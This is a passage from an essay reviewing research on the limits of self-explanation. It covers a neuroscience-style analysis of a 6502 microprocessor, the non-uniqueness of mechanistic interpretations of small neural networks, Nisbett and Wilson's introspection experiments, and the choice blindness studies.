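*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) argues that the same limit applies to the nurse herself, even though she is not observing from outside. The proof uses quantum theory, but the paper says that for classical systems the result follows from Moore's theorem.

When one system measures another, information crosses a boundary between them, and the measuring system needs a physical standard to interpret it, such as a metre stick for length. Fully describing the part that does the measuring takes more bits than that part can read, so it cannot work out its own complete input-output function. One part of a system has the same problem with another part, because it has access only to what crosses the boundary between them. According to Fields and colleagues, it cannot determine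 what causes the other part's behaviour to change, and adding another layer of monitoring would not give it a complete account.

Fields and colleagues conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", but this doesn't follow, because an incomplete report can still be grounded. A fuel gauge doesn't represent its own wiring, but its needle still moves because the fuel level changes. They accept that a system can have a useful model of itself, provided the model remains an incomplete heuristic that the system cannot test by observing itself. Their theorem also applies to a system that observes another, so if incompleteness were enough for confabulation, neuroscientists' accounts of other people's brains would be confabulation too.

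Opening the box removes some of these limits, since anyone with the full table of states can see whether it is Box A or Box B. Fields and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which shows that no general method can determine what an arbitrary program computes, even for someone who has the program. But the theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory, and it does not rule out determining what a particular program does. With large systems, the more pressing problem is that researchers may have every detail and still be unable to interpret it.

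### A microprocessor as a test animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Enthusiasts had already photographed the silicon under a microscope, reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors, and written a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated the start-up of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as three behaviours of an animal, and each transistor as a cell they could record from or destroy.

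They first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game, but a careless investigator might have concluded from these results that one of them was specifically for *Donkey Kong*.

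Recordings of the chip's activity were just as easy to misread. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and found a few transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. None of the five they show is directly involved in setting that brightness. When they averaged activity over patches of the chip, as brain scans do over patches of tissue, they found rhythms much like those in brains. They knew from the chip's design that these rhythms were by-products of its computation, and that little could be learned from them about how information flowed.

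They then applied Granger causality, which tests whether the past values of one signal improve predictions of another. It correctly indicated that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which stores results. But in *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method therefore identified real variables but did not show what the chip does with them.

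None of this revealed what a computer science student learns about a processor, which is that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts needed to carry it out, such as the unit that does arithmetic. Jonas and Kording conclude that more data would not have helped, since they already had all of it.

One objection is that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Brains evolved rather than being designed, and their neurons are noisy, work in parallel on a huge scale, and have far more inputs than transistors do. Methods that fail on a chip might suit a system whose neighbouring cells do related things, and Jonas and Kording admit that this arguably makes tuning curves more justified for brains. They reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study, because it is small and perfectly predictable, has only one type of transistor, and allows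 any experiment. They also see little reason to think their methods would be more meaningful on brains.

That reply has some force, but the study tested a rather passive kind of science. Jonas and Kording ran standard analyses on three complicated behaviours and wrote no special programs for the chip. They acknowledge that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. A neuroscientist with a guess about how the chip adds could have given it sums to do and checked whether the suspected circuit behaved as predicted.

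Even crude damage to a system can support true but modest claims, such as that a part is necessary for some function. In the parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage. She finds that those that can't display video properly all have damage to the video card, and rightly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how the computer works. Jonas and Kording likewise showed that particular transistors were necessary for starting *Donkey Kong*, but it would have been a mistake to infer from this what those transistors were for.

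### Too many explanations for one network

Results from the chip could at least be compared with a textbook answer. Artificial neural networks have no such answer, because their internal computations come from training rather than being designed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find these computations by examining and altering the network's activity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests rule out all but one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could list all or nearly all of the candidate explanations.

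Their main example computes "exclusive or", which answers yes if exactly one of its two inputs is on. One algorithm could check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another could check separately for "first without second" and "second without first", and answer yes if it finds either. The two algorithms always give the same answers, but they take different steps to reach them.

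One common way to explain a neural network is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out what its neurons compute. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that worked perfectly. On average, they could interpret each one as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways, all consistent with the activity of its neurons.

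Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. To test a match, they run the network on one input, replace the activity of those neurons with their activity on a different input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the same network. They found that 159 different matches between steps and neurons passed every such test, including at least one for each algorithm.

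In these counts, explanations are incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm. The circuit test also shows only that part of the network can do the job alone, and the whole network may do it differently. Either kidney in Craver's example might pass that test as the complete mechanism for regulating body fluids. But that limitation doesn't explain the 159 matches, because researchers carry out the swaps within the whole network.

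Making the networks larger made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though Méloux and colleagues found no clear further reduction beyond four tasks. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and nobody has shown whether the problem grows or shrinks at that scale.

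Researchers could set stricter requirements for explanations. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, and it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it used one extra neuron. Méloux and colleagues think it is more promising to require that an explanation account for the whole state of the network and give causal grounds for anything it leaves out.

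One can also reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. It may be good enough if it correctly predicts what the network will do and lets engineers change its behaviour reliably. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists "pragmatic" research, which aims at useful interventions, separately from "ambitious" research, which seeks a complete account of the mechanism.

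This is a reasonable standard for engineers, but it doesn't settle whether a self-explanation is true. Suppose the nurse says she ruled out the long drives before she looked at the pay. A model in which she checked the pay first might predict her choices perfectly and help a hospital recruit her, but it would still contradict what she said.

### Claims that every candidate supports

Investigators can verify a claim without identifying the whole mechanism if the claim is true under every candidate mechanism that fits the evidence. Both of the nurse's procedures imply that pay affected whether she accepted a nearby job, so if she says it did, investigators can confirm this without knowing which procedure she used. Her choices alone cannot confirm that she considered the drive first, because that is true under one procedure and false under the other. Timing or eye movements might confirm it,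 if the investigators have independent reasons to think that she made the checks one after the other.

The same goes for grounding. An investigator can show that the nurse's answer depends on the process behind her choice without a complete account of her brain. It would be enough to find a result that every plausible account with this dependence predicts and no plausible account without it can explain. As with the friend's remark at the quiz, changing only the offer will not provide that result.

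All of this depends on the list of candidate mechanisms. If the true mechanism is missing, a false claim can hold under every candidate on the list, just as an experimenter who wrongly assumes that a box has at most four states will be too confident after four presses. But if investigators include every conceivable mechanism, hardly any claim about the nurse's reasons will pass, and neither will most claims about anything else they study.

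## Experiments in which the cause of a choice is planted

Experimenters can get round part of this problem by introducing one of the causes themselves. Suppose they give a hint to a randomly chosen half of the people in a study, and those people solve a puzzle far more often than the rest. The hint must have helped some of them, even if nobody knows what else contributed or how the hint worked. The experimenters can then ask people how they solved the puzzle and count how many mention the hint. The hint is a planted cause, an influence that the experimenters know about because they put it there. Nisbett and Wilson base most of their case on such experiments, some by other psychologists and some their own.

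### The two-cord problem and other early evidence

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, but the room was full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. People easily found three solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and after each one Maier asked for another. Most could not find the fourth, which was to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging and catch it while holding the other. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier wandered across the room and casually set one of the cords moving. They then typically thought of the pendulum within 45 seconds.

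When Maier asked how the idea had come to them, people said things like "It just dawned on me". A psychology professor reported picturing monkeys swinging from trees at the same moment the solution appeared. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord.

Before giving the real hint, a moving cord, Maier showed some people a weight twirling on a cord, which he had established was no help. Everyone who saw the twirling weight said that it had helped and that the moving cord had not. If a third of people could tell that the moving cord had influenced them, some of this group should still have said so. Nisbett and Wilson therefore doubt that the people who correctly named the moving cord did so by introspection. They caution that Maier used only one kind of puzzle, and that people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words.

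In a 1966 experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, people took electric shocks of increasing strength. Some of them first swallowed an inert pill that they were told would cause palpitations and trembling hands, which are also effects of being shocked. The experimenters expected these people to blame the pill for their symptoms and so tolerate stronger shocks. They accepted four times as much current as people who could only blame the shocks. But only three of the twelve who had taken the pill said they had attributed any symptoms to it. One man gave a typical explanation for how much he had tolerated, saying that he had built radios as a boy and had perhaps got used to shocks. When the experimenters explained their theory, people usually replied that many others probably did reason like that, but they had not. They may have been right, because the experimenters had planted the pill but only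 inferred the reasoning. Even so, the pill had somehow made them accept more current, and most of them did not know it.

Latané and Darley found in many experiments that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. They asked participants "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly" whether the others had influenced them, and the participants always said no. Nisbett and Wilson point out that people may not want to admit that something so trivial kept them from helping.

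### Nisbett and Wilson's own experiments

Nisbett and Wilson then ran a series of small studies of everyday judgements, in which people had less reason to protect their self-image. They made sure that people knew about both the planted cause and their own response, so people could miss only the connection between the two.

In one study, 81 male students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Nisbett and Wilson expected the pair "ocean–moon" to make them more likely to say "Tide". On average, eight such pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one when explaining an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly, about a third of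 the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect.

In two other studies, passers-by in shops judged clothes in what they thought was a consumer survey. In one, 378 people compared four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Nisbett and Wilson had tried, without success, to vary the smell of the clothes, but they noticed that people favoured items further to the right. People chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Because the researchers had not predicted this effect, it needs more confirmation than a predicted one would, though it did appear in both studies.

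Another study used a filmed interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and rigid and distrustful in the other. Most people who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups denied that their liking for the man had affected their ratings of these traits. Those who saw the cold version said that the traits had made them like him less. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that this group had reversed cause and effect. The experiment shows that the teacher's manner changed how people rated his accent. But his accent was the same in both versions, so it may also have made some people like him less, as they said.

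Nisbett and Wilson also tested influences that turned out to have no effect. They gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby while washing her. Some copies lacked a description of the baby's messy crib, some lacked a physical description of the baby, and some lacked both. Readers found every version about equally moving, and their average ratings differed by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read about the crib said the passage had increased the scene's emotional impact. Readers whose copies lacked the two passages predicted much the same effects.

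People did better in only one of these studies. Ninety students watched a documentary, some with a power saw running in the hall and others with the projector out of focus. Neither distraction affected their ratings of the film. Of those who heard the saw, 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings, but only 27% of those who watched the blurred film said the same of the focus.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also admit that most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, while many that they expected to have no effect did have one. Overall, their predictions, which relied on general ideas about what influences people, were no more accurate than the participants' reports. This makes it less likely that they had rigged the studies, and it fits their theory rather well.

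### What observers guessed

Nisbett and Wilson argue mainly that people's mistakes were predictable. They described the word-pair study to observers and asked which pairs would affect which answers. The observers' guesses correlated with the students' reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. The students' reports were no more accurate than the observers' guesses, so by Nisbett and Wilson's standard the reports were not evidence of awareness.

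Nisbett and Bellows designed an experiment to test this argument. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied five details:

- whether the file described her as attractive
- whether it gave her a superb academic record
- whether she spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether she had been in a serious car accident
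- whether the reader expected to meet her

Each reader rated how much she liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed. The reader then said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had seen no file answered general questions, such as how someone's attractiveness would affect their liking for her. The experimenters measured the real effect of a detail by comparing the average ratings of readers whose files included it with those of readers whose files did not.

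Nisbett and Bellows predicted that readers would be accurate only about intelligence, because their culture has clear ideas about what indicates it. The correlations, for which 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, matched the prediction.

| Judgement | Readers' reports with observers' guesses | Readers' reports with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
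| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The observers' guesses about intelligence were just as accurate as the readers' reports, with a correlation of 0.98.

Each of these correlations compares averages for five details, so it rests on only five pairs of numbers. With so few pairs, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and two of the four correlations between readers and observers fall short of that. Averages can also hide what individual readers knew about their own ratings, but averaging cannot explain why the reports about liking were so poor. If every reader had correctly reported how much each detail changed her rating, the average reports would have followed the average effects, provided the readers used the scale in roughly the same way.

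In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller objected that several of the studies had used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the data from Nisbett and Bellows and found what they considered clear evidence that the readers had access to their mental processes. *Unconscious influences on decision making*, a critical review by Newell and Shanks (2014), cites later experiments in which people's own reports predicted their responses better than observers did. So the claim that people never do better than observers is too strong, although some of their advantage may come from knowing private facts, as Nisbett and Wilson always allowed.

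### How many people were wrong about themselves

A difference between groups does not show whose answers a planted cause changed, as with the nurses who were offered a short or a long drive. Smith and Miller complain that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that makes them inaccessible to participants. A reader of the Updike scene, for example, saw only one version, so she could not compare her reactions to both. In *Self-reports on mental processes*, Nihm (1984) offers a sarcastic recipe for proving that people lack self-insight. The experimenter puts different people in different conditions, deceives them, and asks them to identify what was varied. When they fail, the experimenter concludes that they don't understand their own behaviour.

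Suppose that 80 shoppers choose among four identical pairs of stockings, and that they would have divided evenly if position had no effect.

| Position | Expected without a position effect | Actual choices | Fewest people that position must have moved there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-most | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Third | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Right-most | 20 | 40 | 20 |

In these invented figures, the right-most pair wins by four to one, but position need only have changed 20 of the 80 choices. If all 80 shoppers deny that it influenced them, as many as 60 may be right. Even among the 40 who took the right-most pair, half might have taken it anyway. But 20 is only the minimum, and position could have changed all 80 choices if it pushed some people to the right and others to the left. So even if the objection is correct, at least 20 of the denials are false, though we can't tell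 which.

Nisbett and Wilson tried to allow for this in the word-pair study. For each target word, they estimated how many students the pair had influenced by comparing how often the word was given by students who had learned the pair and by those who had not. They then divided the number who reported an influence by this estimate to get an "awareness ratio". Suppose 8 of 40 students who had learned "ocean–moon" said "Tide", as did 4 of 40 who had not. The pair would then have influenced about 4 students. If 2 students reported an influence, the ratio would be 50%, and if 8 did, it would be 200%. People who knew what had influenced them should produce a ratio near 100% for every word, but the actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%.

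With numbers this small, chance can change the ratio a great deal. If 6 of the students who had not learned the pair had said "Tide", the estimate would fall from 4 to 2, and the same 2 reports would give a ratio of 100%. The estimate also leaves out anyone who thought of "Tide" because of the pair but would have said it anyway, so a ratio above 100% does not prove that people reported influences that were not there. A ratio of 100% also does not prove that the people who reported an influence were the ones who had been influenced. A ratio of zero is stronger evidence that people failed to report an influence, as long as the pair influenced more than one or two of them.

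Other results leave less room for doubt. A commenter on *The limits of introspection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the people who noticed the experimenters' influence could account for the whole difference between the groups, using the shock experiment as an example. Suppose the nine people who did not credit the pill had taken the same current as the comparison group. For the average of all twelve to be four times as high, the other three would each have had to take thirteen times as much. That is hard to believe, so the pill probably influenced some of those who said they hadn't thought about it. The Updike readers' reports are also hard to defend. If 86% of them were right that the crib passage increased the impact, the average should have gone up, unless the increase was tiny or the passage strongly reduced the impact for the rest.

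The objection is weakest when experimenters measure the same people before and after. In a 1973 study by Goethals and Reckman, high school students gave their opinions on 30 issues, including the busing of schoolchildren to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the experimenters put them in groups of three who agreed about busing, with a fourth student who secretly worked for the experimenters and argued the opposite. Most of those who had supported busing turned against it, and its opponents became much less opposed. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original opinions and warned that the answers would be checked. The former supporters recalled having been against busing all along, while students in a control group remembered their opinions accurately. No student said that the discussion had changed his mind.

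Here the experimenters knew how much each student's opinion had changed. But the students may have forgotten their earlier opinions, in which case we learn more from the study about memory than about whether they could have noticed the change as it happened.

### What position did to the shoppers

Newell and Shanks take up another of Smith and Miller's arguments, that the interviewers asked the shoppers about the wrong cause. People usually inspected the stockings from left to right. If the pairs are identical, a shopper who follows the rule "if the next pair is no worse than the last, prefer it" will end up with the right-most one, although she compared only their quality. Position mattered only because it determined the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views a different flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to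 say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

Some people chose the left-most pair, which nobody would do if everyone followed this rule strictly, so a looser version fits better. Identical pairs may feel slightly different each time someone handles them. If each shopper prefers the new pair to her current favourite half the time, then of 80 shoppers, 40 will finish with the fourth pair, 20 with the third, and 10 each with the second and the first. These figures match the invented table exactly, and they don't require any shopper to prefer the right-hand side.

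On this account, a shopper who says "I chose these because the knit is finer" is wrong about the knit but right about why she chose the stockings. Bortolotti suggests another way this could happen, in which position makes one pair stand out, so that it looks brighter to one person and feels softer to another. She still thinks it most plausible that the shoppers were confabulating.

Whether the shoppers' denials were true depends on how they understood the question about position. A shopper would be right to deny choosing the pair because it was on the right, but probably wrong to say that she would have chosen it whatever the order. Newell and Shanks say that to demonstrate an unconscious influence, Nisbett and Wilson needed to show that people deny comparing the items one after another, which they never asked about. Nisbett and Wilson could also have made some people start from the right.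 If those people had favoured the left-most pair, the order of inspection would have been the cause.

Newell and Shanks's argument can be taken too far. They distinguish what triggers a decision at the moment of choice from the earlier causes of that trigger, and they think people need only know about the trigger. The same reply would work for the word pairs, because "ocean–moon" may have brought Tide to mind, and the student may then have said it because he knew the brand well. But if critics can dismiss every cause that people miss as too remote, no experiment could show that people don't know why they chose something. In a commentary on the review, Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that evidence for unconscious influences is only as good as the measure of what people can report, but they think Newell and Shanks understate that evidence.

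*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, rejects the sceptical reading of the stocking study. It argues that the proper target of introspection is the process of deciding, and that sceptics have mistakenly looked for knowledge of what caused that process. It also argues that they have confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back. If this is right, the shoppers could have introspected perfectly well without knowing anything about the effect of position. Their explanations would still be no better, because someone who asks "Why did you choose these?" often wants to know about the causes that introspection leaves out.

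### How the debate stalled

Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion was more cautious than its reputation suggests. They claimed that any access people have to their own mental processes is too weak to produce accurate reports a few seconds or minutes later. They did not claim that people could never observe these processes, and they suggested that experimenters might interrupt a process as it happened or train people to attend to it. They also conceded that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the Updike readers may have said what they thought the experimenters wanted to hear.

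Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, gave this last problem much more weight and argued that it invalidates the data. They also considered agreement between participants and observers a confounded test. If both groups are working out what the experimenter expects, for example, they will agree whether or not the participants have any access to their own thinking.

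In 1980 the psychologist Peter White claimed to have refuted Nisbett and Wilson. He hypothesised that people report causes more accurately when they remember the events of the process. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed his data and found no evidence for this, and a new experiment with 51 students did not support it either. This work tested White's experiment, so it does not show whether the stocking result would replicate.

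Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) report in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that White himself came to think the original proposal was "at present untestable". He argued that investigators could hardly find out whether introspective access had contributed to a report, and could not assume that such access would make the report more accurate. Smith and Miller had already objected that Nisbett and Wilson's position was unfalsifiable, and recommended asking under what conditions people have access instead of whether they have it. Johansson and colleagues credit White's 1988 review of the debate's first decade with documenting how inconclusive the debate had become.

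Wilson seems to have softened his view as well. In a 1978 paper on four of the experiments, Wilson and Nisbett warned that people's reports may have little value as a guide to what influenced them. According to the Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson acknowledged in 2002 that the 1977 claims were too far-reaching.

The accurate reports in Nisbett and Wilson's own review suggested a better method. Outside experiments on simple learning, almost all of them came from studies in which clinical psychologists or stockbrokers each judged many cases. Researchers could estimate from one stockbroker's judgements how much weight he gave to factors such as a company's growth prospects, and compare that with what he said. Almost all of these studies found at least some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that the experts were reciting rules from their training, and proposed asking a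 stockbroker about his neighbour's weights as well as his own. If his answers about himself predicted his judgements no better than his answers about his neighbour did, they would be no evidence of self-awareness. In 2025, Morris and colleagues again compared individuals' reports with their choices, using models fitted to each person's choices.

Johansson and colleagues blame the stalemate on a lack of clear cases to compare. Nisbett and Wilson thought that nearly all explanations contain some confabulation, but nobody could identify a certainly genuine report to compare with a confabulated one. To solve this, Johansson and colleagues secretly replaced the photograph a participant had chosen with the one she had rejected, then asked her why she had chosen it.

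## Experiments in which a person's choice is secretly swapped

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, made the swap with a card trick. The experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one she found more attractive. On a swapped trial, he had hidden a copy of the other photograph behind each one. He laid the photographs face down and slid the copy behind her choice across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. The participant picked up a picture of the woman she had rejected, and the experimenter asked why she had chosen that face.

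Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs. The experimenter swapped the participant's choice in the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs, and asked for reasons on those trials and on three trials without a swap. Some people had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. Two people saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly. Excluding them left 354 swapped trials.

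On 46 of these trials (13%), people gave some sign at the time that something was wrong. An interviewer later asked them increasingly pointed questions, then described the trick and asked whether they had noticed anything like it. Those who said yes could look through the photographs and pick out the swapped ones. Counting these later identifications, even those from people who also picked out unswapped photographs, people detected no more than 26% of the swaps. They noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time, but not when the two faces were less alike. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have noticed such a swap. When they heard what had happened, many were surprised and some did not believe it.

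Johansson and colleagues named this effect choice blindness. The term covers both failing to notice the swap and noticing it but not saying so, though these may have quite different causes.

### Reasons for a face they had rejected

Some of the explanations could not have been true. Suppose a participant chose a photograph of a blonde woman, was handed one of a dark-haired woman instead, and said she had chosen it for the dark hair. She had seen the dark hair before choosing, but on the woman she rejected, so it can't be why she chose the other. Her answer much more likely came from the photograph in her hand. In the stocking study, nobody could tell which shoppers were wrong about their own reasons, but here we can show that a particular person's answer is wrong.

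Other people mentioned features that only their original choice had, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. This shows that the person remembered a smile, but not that the smile decided the choice, so Johansson and colleagues overstate the evidence when they call such an answer an unquestionable case of truthful report. An answer such as "she has a nice face" reveals even less, because it fits either woman.

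The researchers had expected people to sound vaguer, less emotional and less certain when they explained a swapped choice. Independent raters who read the 2005 answers found no such differences. In 2006, Johansson and colleagues analysed new answers from 80 people: 228 explaining real choices and 163 explaining swapped choices that went undetected. The experimenter had encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute by nodding, smiling and asking for more. The researchers then counted hedges such as "perhaps", pauses, laughter, pronouns and types of word, among other features.

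They found two differences, both in the longer answers. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of the words about swapped ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the 2005 answers, and with so many comparisons both could easily be due to chance. The same methods found more than twenty differences between men's and women's answers, so they were sensitive enough to detect some differences.

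### How often people notice

Later experiments produced very different detection rates. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues ran a computer version with 32 people in Singapore, who typed their reasons. The participants mentioned the swap on 27 of 160 swapped trials (17%), and 12 of them mentioned at least one. Another 12 described the swaps when asked in a questionnaire about problems with the task. Finally, the researchers told participants that only one of two groups had seen swapped faces, and 26 of the 32 placed themselves in that group, though some may have been guessing.

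Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, asked 87 pupils aged 11 to 16 to choose between objects such as classroom chairs. The pupils were then shown the object they had turned down on a computer and had to write why they had chosen it. About 10% wrote that something was wrong, but about 55% identified the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. About half the pupils believed that their headmaster would use their choices to refurnish the school, but this made no clear difference to how many noticed the swap. In a second experiment, children aged 7 to 10 chose between toys, and between 51% and 63% told the experimenter about the swap on the spot, depending on their age and the question. The difference between the two experiments may not be due to age, because the younger children did a different task and dealt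 with the experimenter face to face.

People may notice swaps more often on subjects they know well. *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) describes a study in which people answered questions about their own past rule-breaking and accepted only about 10% of the answers that experimenters had altered. It also describes two studies in which witnesses picked a person from a set of photographs and experimenters then told them they had picked someone else. Witnesses missed 41% of the changes in one study and at most 6% in the other. The rate in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often people would notice a swap elsewhere.

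### Forgetting, not noticing and not saying

Someone who doesn't report a swap may have forgotten which face she chose, may remember it but never compare it with the photo in her hand, or may notice the difference and not mention it.

Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, tested whether people had forgotten their original answers. They altered ratings instead of swapping faces. First, 88 people rated how sympathetic 20 women looked, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers then displayed the ratings again on a computer and asked for reasons for ten of them, three of which had been shifted by three points. People objected to 107 of the 264 altered ratings (40.5%).

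The researchers later told participants that some ratings were false and asked them to recall their original ones. People recalled the exact rating about 46% of the time, whether or not the computer had altered it. They recalled 52% of the originals when they had caught the alteration and 43% when they had missed it, a difference that could be due to chance. Sagana and colleagues admit that some people may have judged the face afresh and reached the same number. But those people could have done the same when the false rating appeared, and would then have had a reason to object. So forgetting can't be the whole reason people miss swaps, at least for ratings. Johansson and colleagues likewise had no doubt that most people in the card experiment would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them.

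It is harder to find out whether people notice a swap and say nothing. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that the interviews had ruled out that people were afraid to mention something odd. But his team only asked people to pick out the swapped photographs if they had already said they noticed something.

### What the pupils added

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, asked every participant to pick out the swaps. They also measured participants' pupils, which widen when a person is surprised. In their first experiment, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and guessed which one in each pair had been rated more beautiful in a competition. On eight trials, the computer then showed them the photograph they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen. It stayed on the screen for five seconds while an eye tracker recorded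 their pupils, before they explained their choice aloud.

At the end, the researchers told everyone that some choices had been swapped and gave them a sheet showing all the pairs so they could mark the swapped ones. In a second experiment, 23 people did a similar task with black-and-white photographs of women's faces, like those in the original study.

| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
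| Swapped trials | 328 | 184 |
| Swaps mentioned at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps marked afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Unmentioned swaps marked afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Other pairs marked by mistake | 3% | 9% |

There is strong evidence that people shown the colour photographs noticed swaps without mentioning them. Ten people never mentioned a swap while explaining their choices, but afterwards they marked about as many swaps as everyone else did. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Those who mentioned only some of the swaps often said they had kept quiet about others because they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Before revealing the swaps, the researchers asked whether people had noticed anything special, and 30 of the 41 described the swaps, so hindsight can't explain those answers. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with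 remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that", and then gave reasons for choosing the pictures anyway.

In both experiments, people's pupils were wider after swaps than after real choices, and about as wide after unreported swaps as after reported ones. In the first, a simple rule based on pupil size distinguished swapped trials from unswapped ones about 65% of the time, but it did no better than chance at predicting whether someone would report the swap. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people often notice swaps without reporting them, and that as many as 33 of the 41 people in the first experiment did so at least once. They think this casts doubt on the general validity of choice blindness and on the main conclusions researchers have drawn from it.

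The pupil evidence is weaker than the rest, because pupils can widen without the person being aware of anything wrong. In 2023, Pärnamets and colleagues, including Johansson and Hall, also found wider pupils after swaps that people did not mention, and suggested that this reflected extra mental effort by people who had not noticed. Grassi and colleagues reply that many of their participants clearly had noticed. But in the experiment with faces, pupils widened even after swaps that people neither mentioned nor marked later. Those people may have noticed the swap and forgotten it, or their pupils may have reacted to a mismatch without their being aware of it. The experiment with colour photographs had only 16 usable trials of this kind, too few to settle the matter.

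The test at the end is an imperfect measure of whether people noticed a swap when it happened. Someone may look at a pair, remember which picture she preferred and which one she had to explain, and realise only then that they were different. With faces, the material closest to the original experiment, people marked fewer than a third of the swaps they had not mentioned. They may never have noticed the others, or they may have failed to mark them because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember.

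It is also easier to blame a computer or a slip of the finger for a wrong picture than to explain how a card changed on its way across a table. Grassi and colleagues see no reason why silent noticing would be limited to computer versions, but they did not test the card trick. Many participants in the 2005 study reacted with surprise and disbelief, which suggests that at least some of them had noticed nothing. Even so, the proportion who noticed may have been higher than the 13% who spoke up at the time.

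Whether a participant noticed the swap also affects how to interpret her explanation. If she knew she had chosen the other picture and praised this one to be cooperative, her explanation was insincere and therefore not a confabulation. She may also have changed her mind. One participant who later marked the swap correctly had explained that the two pictures looked similar, "but then this one - it looks more vivid". That could be an honest account of why she now preferred it.

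### What people prefer afterwards

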